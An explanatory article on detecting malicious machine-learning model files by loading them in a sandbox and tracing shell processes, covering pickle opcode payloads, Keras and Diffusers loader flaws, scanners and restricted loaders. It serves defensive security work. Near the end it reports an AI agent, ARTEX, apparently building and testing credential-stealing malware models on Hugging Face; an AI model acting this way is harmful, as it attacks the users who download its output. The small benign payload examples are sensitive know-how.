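# Running machine learning models in a sandbox to detect unexpected shell processes during loading

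## Model files, processes and sandboxes

Sandboxed model loading is a security check for machine learning models from untrusted sources. A defender loads the model in an isolated environment, called a sandbox, and records which programs start during loading. If one of them is a command shell, the file probably contains hidden code. The check is needed because several common model formats store instructions as well as numbers, and a computer may run those instructions when it loads the file.

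### Model files and loading

A trained model consists mostly of weights, the numerical values adjusted during training. A model file stores the model so that it can be reused without repeating the training. What else the file holds depends on its format. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) describes a range from files that hold only weights to files that store whole program objects, which may become executable again when the file is opened. SafeTensors and GGUF are weights-only formats. Pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects, is at the other end of the range, and its files consist of instructions that can call functions. According to Hugging Face's documentation page *Pickle Scanning*, pickle is the default format for the weights of PyTorch, a widely used framework (software library) for building and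 running models. Weights-only files are safer to open, but users still have to trust the source of the model's architecture and any custom code.

Most people who use a model did not train it. Reuse saves time, money and expertise (Ali and Case, 2026, *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*), and public sites called model hubs make it easy. The largest, Hugging Face, hosts more than a million machine learning artifacts and has 18.9 million visitors a month, according to *Malicious ML Model Detection by Learning Dynamic Behaviors* (Nambiar, Pradhan and Soremekun, 2026). Anyone can upload or download a model there. Automated pipelines also select, fine-tune or deploy models from hubs before any human has looked at them, as Ali and Case point out in *The Model Is the Malware*.

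To use a downloaded model, a program first has to load it. In PyTorch this takes one line:

```python
model = torch.load("model.pt")
```

When that line runs, the framework reads the file, rebuilds the model's structure in memory (a step called deserialization), restores the weights and returns an object that is ready for use. According to the documentation of PyTorch's *torch.load*, the weights normally go from disk into main memory, and then to the device that held them when the file was saved, often a graphics processor. The loading phase lasts until the function returns. The inference phase comes later, when the model processes inputs. Hidden code can run in either phase, but an attacker who uses the loading phase only needs the victim to open the file.

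The same PyTorch page has a warning never to load data from an untrusted source, and the documentation of Python's *pickle* has a similar one. Since version 2.6, PyTorch has loaded files in a restricted mode by default, which accepts only arrays of numbers, simple data types and any other types the user has approved. PyTorch's developers explained in the notice *BC-Breaking Change* that they changed the default because the old one passed the file to pickle, which can import and execute arbitrary functions. The new default helps a good deal, but a user can switch it off with one argument, and other frameworks have their own loaders. Digregorio and colleagues do not assume that such protections are on, and they cite earlier work in which protections of this kind failed to stop some attacks.

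### Processes, shells and system calls

A process is a running program. It cannot read the disk, use the network or start another program by itself. It has to ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, and each such request is a system call. A shell is a program, such as sh or bash, that takes text and runs it as commands. Two harmless lines of Python bring all of these together:

```python
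import os
os.system("date")
```

The script prints today's date by starting a shell. On Linux, Python passes the word "date" to a library function whose manual page is *system(3)*. The function behaves as if it created a child process, which is a running program started by another running program. The child then runs /bin/sh, the system's standard shell, with "date" as the command. It becomes the shell by making a system call named execve, which replaces the current program with a new one. The manual page *EXECVE(2)* notes that a successful call never returns, because the program that made it has been replaced. The Python script continues only after the shell has run the date program and finished.

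An observer who cannot see the Python code can still detect the shell from a trace, the recorded sequence of system calls. The trace shows that a Python process created a child, and that the child became /bin/sh with the word "date" among its arguments. From this, the observer can tell that the script used a shell to run date. The trace would show the same thing if the script had reached the shell through an obscure library function that nobody had thought to check.

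To load an ordinary model, the framework opens a file and reads a great deal of data from it into memory. Nambiar and colleagues observe that harmless models rarely use execve, because they do not typically run arbitrary code or need a shell (a program that interprets typed commands). Ravia (2025), in *Protections from model supply chain attacks are inherently flawed*, goes further and argues that a complete list of abnormal operations is very easy to draw up, since models essentially just read their file from disk.

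Digregorio and colleagues give a more general reason to expect this regularity by contrasting models with ordinary software. One text editor may have good reason to touch a cache folder that another never uses, so judging what is normal requires knowing the particular program. A model is a variation within what its framework can do rather than a separate program in this sense, so models loaded through the same function should interact with the host computer in much the same way.

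Ravia's "very easy" seems too strong. Ali and Case report that a single call to torch.load can produce thousands of system calls, many of them from the framework's internals, the set-up of the graphics processor or third-party packages. Some look alarming out of context. For example, Nambiar and colleagues show the trace of a harmless model in which the process opens a network socket (an endpoint for network traffic) and attaches it to the machine's own internal address. A detector that treated every socket as an attack would flag that model. A shell is a much stronger signal than a socket, but it is a reason to investigate, not proof of an attack. Attribution means working out whether the model file, the framework or the surrounding environment started the shell, which cannot be settled from the trace alone.

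In a case from March 2026, someone uploaded a malicious model to Hugging Face that appeared to be a version of the language model Qwen2. Its weights should have taken up about 300 megabytes, but the main file was 10.2 kilobytes. When loaded, it started bash and opened a connection to a remote computer to create a reverse shell, a shell that connects out to an attacker's machine and takes commands from it. Ali and Case found the file after three days and 108 downloads, during which none of the hub's scanners had flagged it. They traced the activity from the Python process that loaded the model through three further processes, each the child of the one before.

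### What the attacker can do

The attacker in this literature has at least an account on a model hub. The attacker can create or alter a model file, put a payload in it (the code or command to be run) and publish the file under a plausible name. Digregorio and colleagues also allow for delivery by email or cloud storage. The attacker has no prior access to the victim's machine, so the payload does not run until somebody loads or runs the model.

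The payload then has the privileges of the process that loaded the file, so it can read, change or delete anything the user can. On a researcher's workstation, this may include login keys, access tokens for cloud services and unpublished data. The payload gains control of the whole machine only if the user is already working as administrator or the payload exploits a second weakness.

Ali and Case assume an attacker who knows the limits of the hubs' scanners and can test a file against them before publishing it. This is realistic because several of the scanners are open source. Nambiar and colleagues let the attacker supply the loading instructions as well as the file, and the defender follows them much as a user would follow the example code on a model's page. They also assume that the attacker does not use anti-debugging techniques, which interfere with attempts to observe a program. This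 assumption simplifies an experiment, but a real attacker could use such techniques.

The defender assumes that nobody has tampered with the framework or the kernel beforehand, though an attacker may still misuse legitimate framework functions. The threat model excludes attacks on a model's predictions. If someone has corrupted the training data so that a model misclassifies certain images, the model can load and run without making any unusual system calls, so process monitoring will not reveal the fault.

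### Containing harm and producing evidence

The sandbox is usually a container, which isolates a group of processes but shares the host's kernel, or a virtual machine, which simulates a whole computer with its own kernel. It serves two purposes here that are easy to confuse.

A sandbox has two jobs. The first is to contain harm. If the payload deletes files or looks for keys, it should find only disposable files and no real keys. Ali and Case, for instance, did all their analysis in isolated virtual machines without sensitive data. The second job is to record a trace that someone can examine afterwards as evidence.

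Containment and observation are separate aims, and a setup can achieve one without the other. A user who loads a model in a locked-down container, sees it work and then copies it to a workstation has contained any harm from the first run but learned almost nothing about what the second will do. A user who traces the load on the workstation itself may record a theft in detail without preventing it. The two aims can also conflict. Cutting off the network makes the run safer, but a payload that needs to download its main component will then stop early and leave less to observe.

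Most existing checks on hubs are static. A static scanner inspects a model file without loading it, typically by comparing its contents against a denylist, a list of forbidden functions. This is fast and can catch a payload that would never have run in the sandbox. But Python's packages contain far too many functions for a denylist to be complete, as Ravia argues, and a harmless model may use a listed function for a legitimate purpose, which produces a false positive. Dynamic analysis loads or runs the model and observes what it does. An attacker can hide a call to a shell, but the shell has to start to be of use, and the kernel receives a request when it does. However, dynamic analysis covers only what happens in that one run, so it misses a malicious model whose payload stays idle, which is a false negative. Ali and Case, whose own system is dynamic, conclude that robust detection needs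 both methods.

### The procedure in outline

Systems differ a good deal in their details, but a sandboxed check comes down to five steps.

1. Prepare the environment. The defender sets up a container or virtual machine with the framework that the model needs, leaves out all real credentials, restricts the network and copies in the model file.
2. Load the model. A short script calls the framework's loading function. It is best to import the framework beforehand, so that the framework's own start-up activity stays out of the way.
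3. Record what happens. A monitoring tool, already active before the load begins, logs the system calls of the Python process and of every process that descends from it.
4. Judge the record. The defender, or more often a program, compares the trace with some standard. This may be a denylist of suspicious actions, an allowlist (a list of the only actions permitted) or a statistical profile of how harmless models behave.
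5. Discard the environment. The defender keeps the trace and the verdict and destroys everything else, even after a quiet run, since the payload may have changed something that the monitoring did not cover.

Malware analysts have long run suspicious programs in sandboxes to see what they do, but applying this method to model files is recent. In 2024 Casey and colleagues carried out what Digregorio and colleagues describe as the first large-scale study of this kind on Hugging Face. Casey's team traced Python functions and system calls while models loaded, and searched the results for a fixed set of suspicious operations, such as starting a program or opening a network connection. At the Black Hat USA security conference in 2025, Ravia presented sandbox tracing of loading and inference, and compared it with antivirus software, which had moved from matching known signatures to running suspect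 programs in isolation.

More complete systems appeared in 2026. DynaHug, by Nambiar and colleagues, uses a classifier trained on the traces of harmless models. RE-MOAT, by Digregorio and colleagues, uses allowlists for separate phases of a model's use. ModelShield, by Ali and Case, links each system call to the model operation that triggered it. They presented it at the DEF CON 34 security conference and published a full account in November.

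## How loading a model file can start a shell

The contents of a model file can determine which functions run on the computer that loads it, and DynaHug, RE-MOAT and ModelShield all look for the effects of this weakness. The best-known way to start a shell is through a pickle file, which is a small program. Some formats that don't use pickle have the same weakness because their loaders look up functions by name and call them. Other models come with separate Python files that the loader runs.

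### Pickle as a stack machine

A pickle file contains instructions called opcodes, and loading the file means carrying them out in order. *Never a dill moment*, a 2021 article by the security company Trail of Bits, calls the part of Python that does this the Pickle Machine. The machine keeps its working values on a stack, where only the top value is accessible. An instruction can add a value to the top (push it) or remove the top one. The machine also has numbered slots, called the memo, for values that later instructions may need again. At the STOP instruction, it returns the value on top of the stack.

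This machine can do damage mainly because its GLOBAL and REDUCE instructions let a pickle program call other Python code. GLOBAL imports a module, which is a unit of Python code, and fetches a function or class from it. REDUCE calls that function or class with arguments from the stack. Without access to outside code, the machine could do little damage, because it has no loops, conditions or arithmetic, and a pickle program cannot rewrite itself while it runs.

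Pickle needs both GLOBAL and REDUCE for ordinary work. To rebuild an object in a model, it uses GLOBAL to find the right class and REDUCE to call something that constructs the object. However, pickle doesn't check whether the function it calls builds an array or runs a command. Trail of Bits adds that GLOBAL is dangerous even without REDUCE, because it imports a module and Python runs a module's code on import.

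Ravia prints the instructions of a small PyTorch file that runs an echo command when someone loads it. With the command shortened to "echo hello", they look like this (the numbers on the left are byte positions):

```
 0: PROTO      2
 2: GLOBAL     'posix system'
16: BINPUT     0
18: BINUNICODE 'echo hello'
33: BINPUT     1
35: TUPLE1
36: BINPUT     2
38: REDUCE
39: BINPUT     3
41: STOP
```

BINPUT copies the top value into the memo. This program never uses the copies, so the table below leaves BINPUT out.

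| Instruction | What the machine does | Stack afterwards (top at the right) |
|---|---|---|
| PROTO 2 | Reads the version of the format | empty |
| GLOBAL 'posix system' | Imports the module posix and pushes its function system | system |
| BINUNICODE 'echo hello' | Pushes the text | system, 'echo hello' |
| TUPLE1 | Takes the text off, wraps it in a tuple with one item and pushes the tuple | system, ('echo hello',) |
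| REDUCE | Takes off the tuple and the function, calls the function and pushes the result | 0 |
| STOP | Returns the top value and ends | empty |

On Linux, posix.system is the same function as os.system. REDUCE takes its arguments as a tuple, Python's fixed sequence of values, even when there is only one. Before REDUCE, the program has only placed a function and a piece of text on the stack. REDUCE calls the function, which runs the command. The 0 left on the stack is the shell's exit status and means success.

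Ravia counts more than 60 opcodes in pickle, and some of them offer other ways to do the same thing. For example, one form of GLOBAL takes the module and function names from the stack. These variants matter much more for a tool that reads the file than for one that records system calls.

### From os.system to /bin/sh

When REDUCE calls os.system, the work passes from the pickle machine to the operating system. The rest is the chain that the two-line date script set off: a child process appears and becomes /bin/sh. A trace of the echo file would contain lines like these, here much simplified:

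```
[python]  clone(...)                                          = 4102
[4102]    execve("/bin/sh", ["sh", "-c", "echo hello"], ...)  = 0
[4102]    write(1, "hello\n", 6)                              = 6
[4102]    exit_group(0)
[python]  wait4(4102, ...)                                    = 4102
```

The number 4102 is the child's process ID. The -c option makes the shell run the next argument as a command. The shell prints "hello" and exits, and Python, which has been waiting, pushes the exit status onto the pickle stack and continues loading. Only one new program starts, because echo is built into the shell. Running date would have required a second execve call, because date is a separate program.

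The clone line alone is poor evidence. Digregorio and colleagues note that the same system call can create either a process or a thread (a separate strand of work inside an existing process), depending on its flags. Frameworks routinely create threads to spread calculations over several processor cores. The execve line is much more informative because it records both the program that started and the command text it received. An attacker can scramble that text, but the shell must still receive a command it can run.

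### Why the code runs first and the model may still work

A current PyTorch file is a zip archive that holds a pickle program and, in separate parts, the weights as raw bytes. To load the model, torch.load runs the program, which creates each array and connects it to its bytes. If somebody has added a call to os.system, it runs as soon as the unpickler reaches it, before the weights are used in any calculation at inference.

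A model file can start a shell without containing any weights. The fake Qwen2 file from March 2026 started bash, though it was far too small to hold a language model's weights.

The echo file would be easy to notice, because torch.load would return the number 0 instead of a model and the user's next line of code would probably fail. An attacker can avoid this by adding instructions to a real model. Trail of Bits demonstrated the method with Fickling, its tool for reading and rewriting pickle files. Its researchers inserted a call that prints a greeting into a pickle file that contained a short list. When they loaded the altered file, Python printed the greeting and returned the original list. Fickling could also convert the altered file into two lines of readable Python. One ran the inserted code and stored the result in an unused variable, and the other built the list.

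The company did the same to a PyTorch model from an official tutorial. When loaded, the altered model listed the files in the current folder and sent them to a remote server. So loading without errors and giving sensible answers is no evidence that a model file is safe.

*Pickle-based model with embedded malicious code*, a reference page from JFrog, another security company, concludes that code which runs automatically from pickle data is very likely to be malicious. Honest authors do ship set-up code with their models, for example to set environment variables, adjust the model to the local machine or download missing packages, but they very rarely put it in the pickle data. Usually the user runs it by hand after reading the instructions, or the library runs it through some other mechanism.

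The page gives no counts to support this claim, which is too broad if it covers every call made through REDUCE, since an ordinary PyTorch file also makes such calls to rebuild its arrays. The claim seems right for calls that start a shell, because rebuilding an array does not require one.

### Formats that contain pickle

People often load pickle without knowing it. JFrog lists PyTorch, joblib and NumPy among the formats that use it internally.

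PyTorch files commonly end in .pt or .bin, but PyTorch also still opens some older container formats. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, by halaali198, reports that the fake Qwen2 model's payload was in one of these, a tar archive, which PyTorch loaded without difficulty although the hub's scanners could not parse it. PyTorch's weights_only option controls a restricted loading mode that runs a reduced version of the pickle interpreter.

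Joblib is a Python library for storing objects that contain large arrays. Data scientists often use it with scikit-learn, a framework for classical machine learning. A joblib file starts as a pickle program, switches to a block of raw array data, and then returns to pickle. Most arrays from NumPy, Python's standard library for numerical work, contain only numbers, but they can also hold arbitrary Python objects, which are stored as another pickle program with its own stack and memo. One joblib file may therefore contain several pickle programs, as Ravia explains. NumPy's loader does not load arrays of objects unless the user explicitly allows pickle.

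A framework may still recommend pickle for some uses even when it offers a format that avoids it. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro et al., 2025) surveys the storage methods that five popular frameworks recommend. XGBoost, a library for models built from decision trees, can save a model as JSON, a plain text format for structured data. But the JSON file omits some training settings, so its developers recommend pickle to users who need to keep them.

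Dill, a variant of pickle, can store a function's compiled code. Ordinary pickle stores only the function's name, so the function must already be on the user's computer. With dill, an author can fit a model with an unusual architecture in a single file, but a payload can also be part of a function that the model calls later, during inference. A trace of the loading phase may then contain nothing unusual.

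### Keras configuration files that lead to function calls

In their 2025 survey, Digregorio and colleagues distinguish code-based formats such as pickle from data-based formats, which describe a model's structure in a form like JSON. A JSON file contains no instructions, but loading a model from one can still run code. After decoding the text, the loader creates the layers it describes by looking up Python classes by name and calling them.

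Keras, a widely used library for building neural networks, is an example of this risk. Its current file format, .keras, is a zip archive of three files: config.json describes the architecture, metadata.json holds general information, and the third holds the weights.

The older problem is with Lambda layers, which let an author use any Python function as a layer of the network. They are handy for small calculations that Keras has no built-in layer for. Keras can store the function's compiled code in the configuration. To rebuild a network, the loader calls each layer once to connect it to the others, so the function runs during loading as well as at inference. Keras 2.13 introduced a safe mode, on by default, that refuses to load Lambda layers containing stored code. The flaw in earlier versions is listed as CVE-2024-3660 in a public catalogue of security flaws.

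CVE-2025-1550 got around safe mode with a file that contained no stored code at all. Akçam, in *Inside CVE-2025-1550*, describes finding the flaw by following a configuration file through the loader. In outline, the loader does the following:

1. It opens the archive and reads config.json, which lists the layers and their connections.
2. For each entry, it imports the module that the entry names and fetches a class or function from it. Before version 3.9, Keras accepted any module on the computer, not just its own.
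3. Normally it gets a layer class and builds a layer from it. If it gets an ordinary function, it treats the function as a finished layer.
4. To reconnect the network, it calls every layer on the inputs recorded in the configuration. If the "layer" is an ordinary function, this is a function call with arguments that the attacker wrote.

Steps 2 and 4 have the same effect as GLOBAL and REDUCE. Akçam soon saw that the loader would import any function, but took longer to find the one step, reconnection, that would also call the function with arguments the attacker chose. Safe mode did not stop the attack because it only checked Lambda layers for stored code. The attack also worked without the archive, since Keras has another function that builds a model directly from JSON text.

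Akçam's demonstration file ran touch, a program that creates an empty file. It started touch directly from Python, so a trace would show an execve call but no shell. A detector that searched only for names such as sh and bash would miss this, but a rule against starting any new program during loading would catch it.

JFrog's *Is TensorFlow Keras “Safe Mode” Actually Safe?* (2025) describes a related method that does start a shell. A Lambda layer can refer to an existing function by name instead of carrying its own code. Keras calls that function with an array of numbers as its first argument, followed by named arguments from the configuration. Few functions are useful to an attacker when called this way, but JFrog's researchers found one in Python's standard library that calls os.system. Their model file used it to list a folder's contents through a shell while safe mode was on.

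GitHub's *Arbitrary Code Execution via Crafted Keras Config for Model Loading* (2025), the official advisory for CVE-2025-1550, lists version 3.9 as the fix. That version stopped the loader from fetching functions from outside Keras's own packages. JFrog called it a partial fix because Keras itself has functions that an attacker can misuse, including one that downloads a file into a folder the caller chooses. Another GitHub advisory, *Keras vulnerable to CVE-2025-1550 bypass via reuse of internal functionality*, confirms JFrog's assessment, describing how a model could still overwrite files on the user's computer with safe mode on.

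This later flaw (CVE-2025-8747) is hard to catch by monitoring processes because the Python process downloads and writes the file itself, without starting a child process. In JFrog's example, it writes a file of login keys to the folder used by SSH, a program for remote access. The attacker could then log in and open a shell hours after the loading run had ended. During loading, a detector could notice the network connection or the write to an unusual folder, but not a shell.

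Safe mode also did nothing for Keras's older .h5 files, and users received no warning of this, according to GitHub's *The Keras Model.load_model method silently ignores safe_mode=True* (2025). Another flaw, CVE-2025-9906, let a model switch safe mode off through Keras's own code during loading. Digregorio and colleagues use this case to argue that monitoring should happen outside the framework, where the model cannot interfere with it so easily. In their 2025 work, they also found six previously unknown flaws in frameworks that advertise secure loading, and each flaw let an attacker run arbitrary code.

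They conclude that no file format can guarantee safe loading. Some formats are still safer than others. Skops, a format for scikit-learn models, also describes objects in JSON, but its loader rejects any type that is neither on its list of trusted types nor approved by the user. An attacker must then find a mistake in the list or rely on a careless user, which is harder than putting a command in a pickle file.

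### TensorFlow operations that touch files or the network

TensorFlow, Google's machine learning framework, has its own format called SavedModel. A SavedModel is a folder that contains the weights, a computation graph and optional extra files. The graph describes the model as a network of operations with data flowing between them, and TensorFlow can run it without the Python code that defined the model.

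Most operations do arithmetic, but some read or write files. A legitimate model may need these to look up words in a vocabulary file, for example. An attacker can put the same operations in a graph for malicious purposes. Digregorio and colleagues cite work by Zhu and colleagues showing that TensorFlow's own functions could give a model access to files and the network at inference time. The survey classifies SavedModel as a format that allows arbitrary code execution by design.

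A sandbox that only loads such a model may record nothing unusual, since these operations run when the model processes an input. RE-MOAT's only check for TensorFlow covers the inference phase. Even during inference, a shell is unlikely to appear, because the TensorFlow process opens the file or connection itself. The trace would show an unexpected path or network address. A shell would start only if the attacker took a further step, such as writing a script that another program later runs.

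ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks, also stores a graph, but limits it to a set of predefined operations. This gives an attacker much less to exploit.

### Code from the model's repository

Some models have an architecture that the user's library does not include. Their developers supply the missing Python code as separate files in the model's repository, the folder on the hub that holds the model's files. In Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for language models, the auto_map entry in config.json points the loader to these code files. The library runs them only if the user has set trust_remote_code to true.

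Ravia points out that well-known models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2, work this way. Storing the weights in SafeTensors does not help, because the Python files can contain any code. PyTorch Hub, which loads models from the code-sharing site GitHub, also fetches a Python script from the author's repository. The practice is common enough that Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) studied it on a large scale across several hubs in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*.

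A user who sets trust_remote_code to true agrees to run a stranger's code. Ravia doubts that most users can judge whether that code is trustworthy. Repository code is also harder to judge with a detector than pickle data, because it often includes set-up code that may have a legitimate reason to start another program. A shell started by repository code still needs an explanation, but it is weaker evidence of an attack than a shell started from a pickle file.

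*FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) showed that turning the option off did not always keep repository code from running in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, which has about 7 million downloads a month. Diffusers loaded a model in two stages. It first downloaded the repository and checked whether the configuration specified custom code. It then read the downloaded copy and decided which code to import. Only the first stage included the check, so an attacker needed a way to make custom code appear afterwards.

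Zaban and Shani found two ways around the check that Diffusers runs in its download stage. In CVE-2026-44827, the import stage turned an empty setting into a file name and imported any file with that name, which the check did not look for. The attacker's file could build on a genuine Diffusers component, so the user still received a fully working model. In CVE-2026-45804, the attacker changed the repository between the check and the main download, a gap of about 0.3 seconds in local tests. Targeting one chosen victim this way would be nearly impossible, but the owner of a popular repository could switch the files back and forth and compromise some of the downloads. A third entry, CVE-2026-44513, covers three variants found by another researcher. In some of these, the user loads a model from a local folder, so Diffusers skips the download stage and its check.

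Version 0.38.0 of Diffusers, released in April 2026, moved the check to the point where the library imports code. The flaws also mean that a sandbox has to test the exact copy the user will run, because a later download may contain different code. How the script loads that copy matters too, since the same library can follow different code paths for a local folder and a hub address.

Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* describes a flaw in Transformers, CVE-2026-4372, that could be exploited without any Python files in the model's repository. Transformers copied every field of config.json into its own settings, including those meant only for internal use. One internal setting selected the code for attention, a central calculation in language models. If its value looked like the name of a hub repository, Transformers downloaded a Python package from there and imported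 it, which ran the package's code. The code ran before the loading function returned, with trust_remote_code off and no warning.

The flaw affected versions from 4.56.0 up to the release of 5.3.0 in March 2026, but only on computers with the optional kernels package. Over 27 weeks, Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions and about 1.7 million of kernels. The number of exposed installations was therefore probably far below 232 million, though the company may be right that the kernels requirement concentrated the risk on servers with graphics processors and valuable credentials. To reproduce the attack, a sandbox would need the vulnerable version, the kernels package and access to the second repository. If any of these were missing, a malicious model would appear harmless.

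Some attacks do not depend on loading the model file. Pluto Security mentions a Hugging Face repository, Open-OSS/privacy-filter, that reached about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. Victims had to run a script from the repository themselves, and the script installed a program that stole passwords and keys. A sandbox that loaded only the model file would not have run the script.

ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's investigation of a campaign that combined several ways to run code during loading in one repository. On November 24, 2026, a new account published what appeared to be a version of the language model Llama 3.2. Its auto_map entry pointed to the attacker's Python files, which ran before the loader read any weights if the user had enabled trust_remote_code. Two pickle files ran the same payload if users loaded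 them without restrictions.

The payload collected environment variables, which often contain passwords and access keys. It also collected a token for Kubernetes, a system that manages containers, and uploaded everything as a new file to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. Python can read these values and upload a file without starting a shell, so a detector that checked only for new processes could miss the theft. A detector that treated all traffic to Hugging Face as normal might also miss the upload.

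JFrog concluded with high confidence that ARTEX, an AI agent running on GPT-5.4, had built and tested the files. Nobody has identified the person who directed it. Fourteen seconds after the first upload, the payload ran on the agent's own machine and published the agent's keys. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, uploaded a second model that contained only code and no weights. Hugging Face displayed no warning about it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and ThreatRoundup reports no known victims.

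### Formats compared

The table below draws mainly on the 2025 survey by Digregorio and colleagues and adds the weights-only formats SafeTensors and GGUF. A GGUF file also carries a chat template, a text pattern that the software applies to each prompt (Düzgün, 2026, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*). The last column covers harmless models as well as attacks, because a shell is useful evidence of an attack only if harmless models rarely start one.

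| Format | Can it run code? | Phase | Does a shell normally appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle, joblib | Yes, by design | Loading; inference if the model contains stored functions | No, but a payload can start one directly |
| PyTorch (.pt, .bin), unrestricted | Yes, through pickle | Loading; sometimes inference | No, but a payload can start one directly |
| PyTorch, weights_only on | Not by design | Loading, if the restrictions fail | No |
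| NumPy | Only arrays of objects, and only if the user allows pickle | Loading | No |
| Keras (.keras) | With safe mode off, or through a flaw | Loading and inference | No; some attacks start a shell, others start a program directly or only write files |
| Keras (.h5), whole model | Yes, through Lambda layers | Loading and inference | No, but a payload can start one |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | Yes, through graph operations | Mainly inference | No, and often not in an attack either |
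| ONNX, Skops, XGBoost JSON | Not by design | – | No |
| SafeTensors | No, but code beside it in the repository can | – | No |
| GGUF | Not through its weights; the template can be a risk if the software does not restrict it | Inference | No |
| Repository code (auto_map) | Yes, with the user's permission or through a flaw | Loading and inference | Rarely, though set-up code may start other programs |

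## Checks made without running the model

Running an untrusted model in a sandbox takes time and an isolated machine, so most defenders try simpler methods first. They can scan the file statically, open it with a loader that refuses most function calls, or accept only a format that cannot call functions. A sandbox run is worth the extra effort for files that these methods misjudge.

### Static scanners

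PickleScan, an open-source tool that Hugging Face uses and helps to develop, judges a pickle file by the functions it imports. Given the file that runs "echo hello", it works roughly like this:

1. It finds the pickle program. In a current PyTorch file, this means opening the zip archive first.
2. It goes through the instructions without carrying them out. Python's standard library has a function for this, as Hugging Face explains.
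3. At each import instruction, it notes the module and the function, here posix and system.
4. It looks them up in two lists. A function on the denylist makes the file dangerous, and a function on the allowlist is acceptable. A function on neither list makes the file suspicious.

The echo file fails because posix.system is on the denylist. A file that used the same function to delete the user's documents would get the same verdict. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) points out that scanners of this kind show which function a file uses but not how it uses it.

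Step 3 can also fail when an import takes its names from the stack, because the scanner has to work out what the stack will hold at that point. PickleScan did this with a simplified imitation of the pickle machine, and Ravia found that a file could make it record the wrong name.

ModelScan, from the security company Protect AI, also relies on a denylist but reads more formats, including Keras's .h5 files and TensorFlow's SavedModel. For a SavedModel, it looks for unsafe operations in the graph. ModelAudit, from Promptfoo, covers even more formats. It caught more of the malicious models that Ali and Case found on Hugging Face than the other three scanners did.

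Fickling, a scanner from Trail of Bits, flags any import that isn't on an allowlist, which its developers made by manually reviewing the imports that model files commonly need. In *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), Trail of Bits reported that 99% of harmless files passed, but Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) reported in *DITTO* that Fickling flagged more than 99% of harmless files. The two teams probably used different lists. Qin's team describes a default list that permits only a few built-in types, such as set and bool, whereas Trail of Bits tested a list written for machine learning.

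PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling each took about a quarter of a second or less per file in tests by Qin and colleagues. ModelShield, which runs each model, takes a median of 12.3 seconds.

### Substitute functions and harmless uses

No denylist is complete, partly because many library functions do little more than pass a command to a function already on the list. An attacker can call one of these unlisted functions instead, although a sandbox trace would still show the shell. Ravia had an AI agent search widely used packages for such functions, and it quickly found dozens that the scanners did not list.

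Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PICKLEBALL*, examined why ModelScan missed nine of their 84 malicious files. Five used functions that were not on its denylist. Three loaded a further payload at run time, so ModelScan never scanned it. The last had a payload after the first STOP instruction, where ModelScan stopped reading. Python would have stopped there too, so that payload could run only if another malicious file loaded it in an unusual way. A longer denylist would have caught the first five files but not the three that loaded a further payload.

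Longer lists also produce more false positives. Python's getattr function, for example, fetches part of an object by name. An attacker can use it to fetch a dangerous function, but YOLO11, a popular image-recognition model, uses it to fetch the method that runs its detection layer. Qin and colleagues inspected 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe and found nothing malicious. Most were adapted YOLO models that used getattr. The Transformers library also writes calls to getattr into the files where it saves training settings, as Ohayon and colleagues note, so a warning may concern a file that the model's author never thought about.

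Newer scanners check more than names. SafePickle calculates the proportion of each type of pickle instruction in a file, and a trained classifier uses those proportions to judge the file. DITTO, the scanner by Qin and colleagues, lets the framework find the pickle program and then simulates the pickle machine, substituting placeholders for risky imports and calls. It discards the routine steps and gives the rest to a language model to assess. In one malicious file, this reduced 258 recorded steps to two: the import of eval, a Python function that runs text as code, and a call to it with the attacker's text.

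DITTO can therefore distinguish a harmless getattr from a harmful one, and it wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of harmless files. But its results depend on which language model it uses. When Qin's team switched to GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 malicious files. These files demonstrated an attack without doing damage, for example by printing a message.

### Restricted loaders

A restricted loader checks the file while loading it. In PyTorch's weights_only mode, the loader compares each import with a short list of functions needed to rebuild ordinary models. If an imported function is not on the list, loading stops with an error before the function can run. The echo file would fail at its GLOBAL instruction. The mode does not restrict Python files in a repository.

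The restrictions also block harmless models. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular Hugging Face repositories that offered only pickle models, and 219 had at least one file that weights_only would block. These files used 36 functions that were not on PyTorch's list, many of them from major libraries such as NumPy and Transformers. Users can add functions to the list, but they have to judge for themselves whether each one is safe.

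Sometimes a library's developers turn off the restricted mode for the user. Flair, a library for analysing text, does this because its models need functions that the mode doesn't allow. One of these models, which finds names in English text, has had more than a million downloads, and Hugging Face's scanner marks some of its imports as suspicious. To establish that the model was harmless, Kellas's team had to go through its operations and then read Flair's source code, which few users would do.

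The restricted mode has also had a serious flaw, CVE-2025-32434. In PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, a specially made file could run code even with weights_only switched on. Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw. The result of a sandbox test can depend on the PyTorch version used, because such a file fails to load in a current version but may start a shell in an old one.

PickleBall, the system by Kellas and colleagues, replaces PyTorch's single list with a separate policy for each library. It works out the policy from the library's source code before anyone opens the model:

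1. It starts with the class of model that the library is supposed to return.
2. If a class specifies a function for rebuilding its objects, PickleBall allows pickle programs to import and call that function. It then examines the types of the function's arguments.
3. If a class specifies no such function, PickleBall allows programs to import the class, and then examines its subclasses and the types of its attributes.
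4. It repeats this for every new class it finds, and stops when none are left.

The resulting policy lists the permitted imports and the permitted calls. For most of the 16 libraries tested, it permitted hundreds of imports but only 61 calls. A policy took a median of 14 seconds to generate and only needs to be regenerated when the library changes.

During loading, PickleBall replaces a forbidden import with a dummy object and raises an error only if something tries to use it. This lets a model load even if it contains, for example, leftover training settings of a type that the analysis missed. PickleBall blocked all the malicious files in the test and loaded 80% of the harmless ones, compared with 62% for weights_only.

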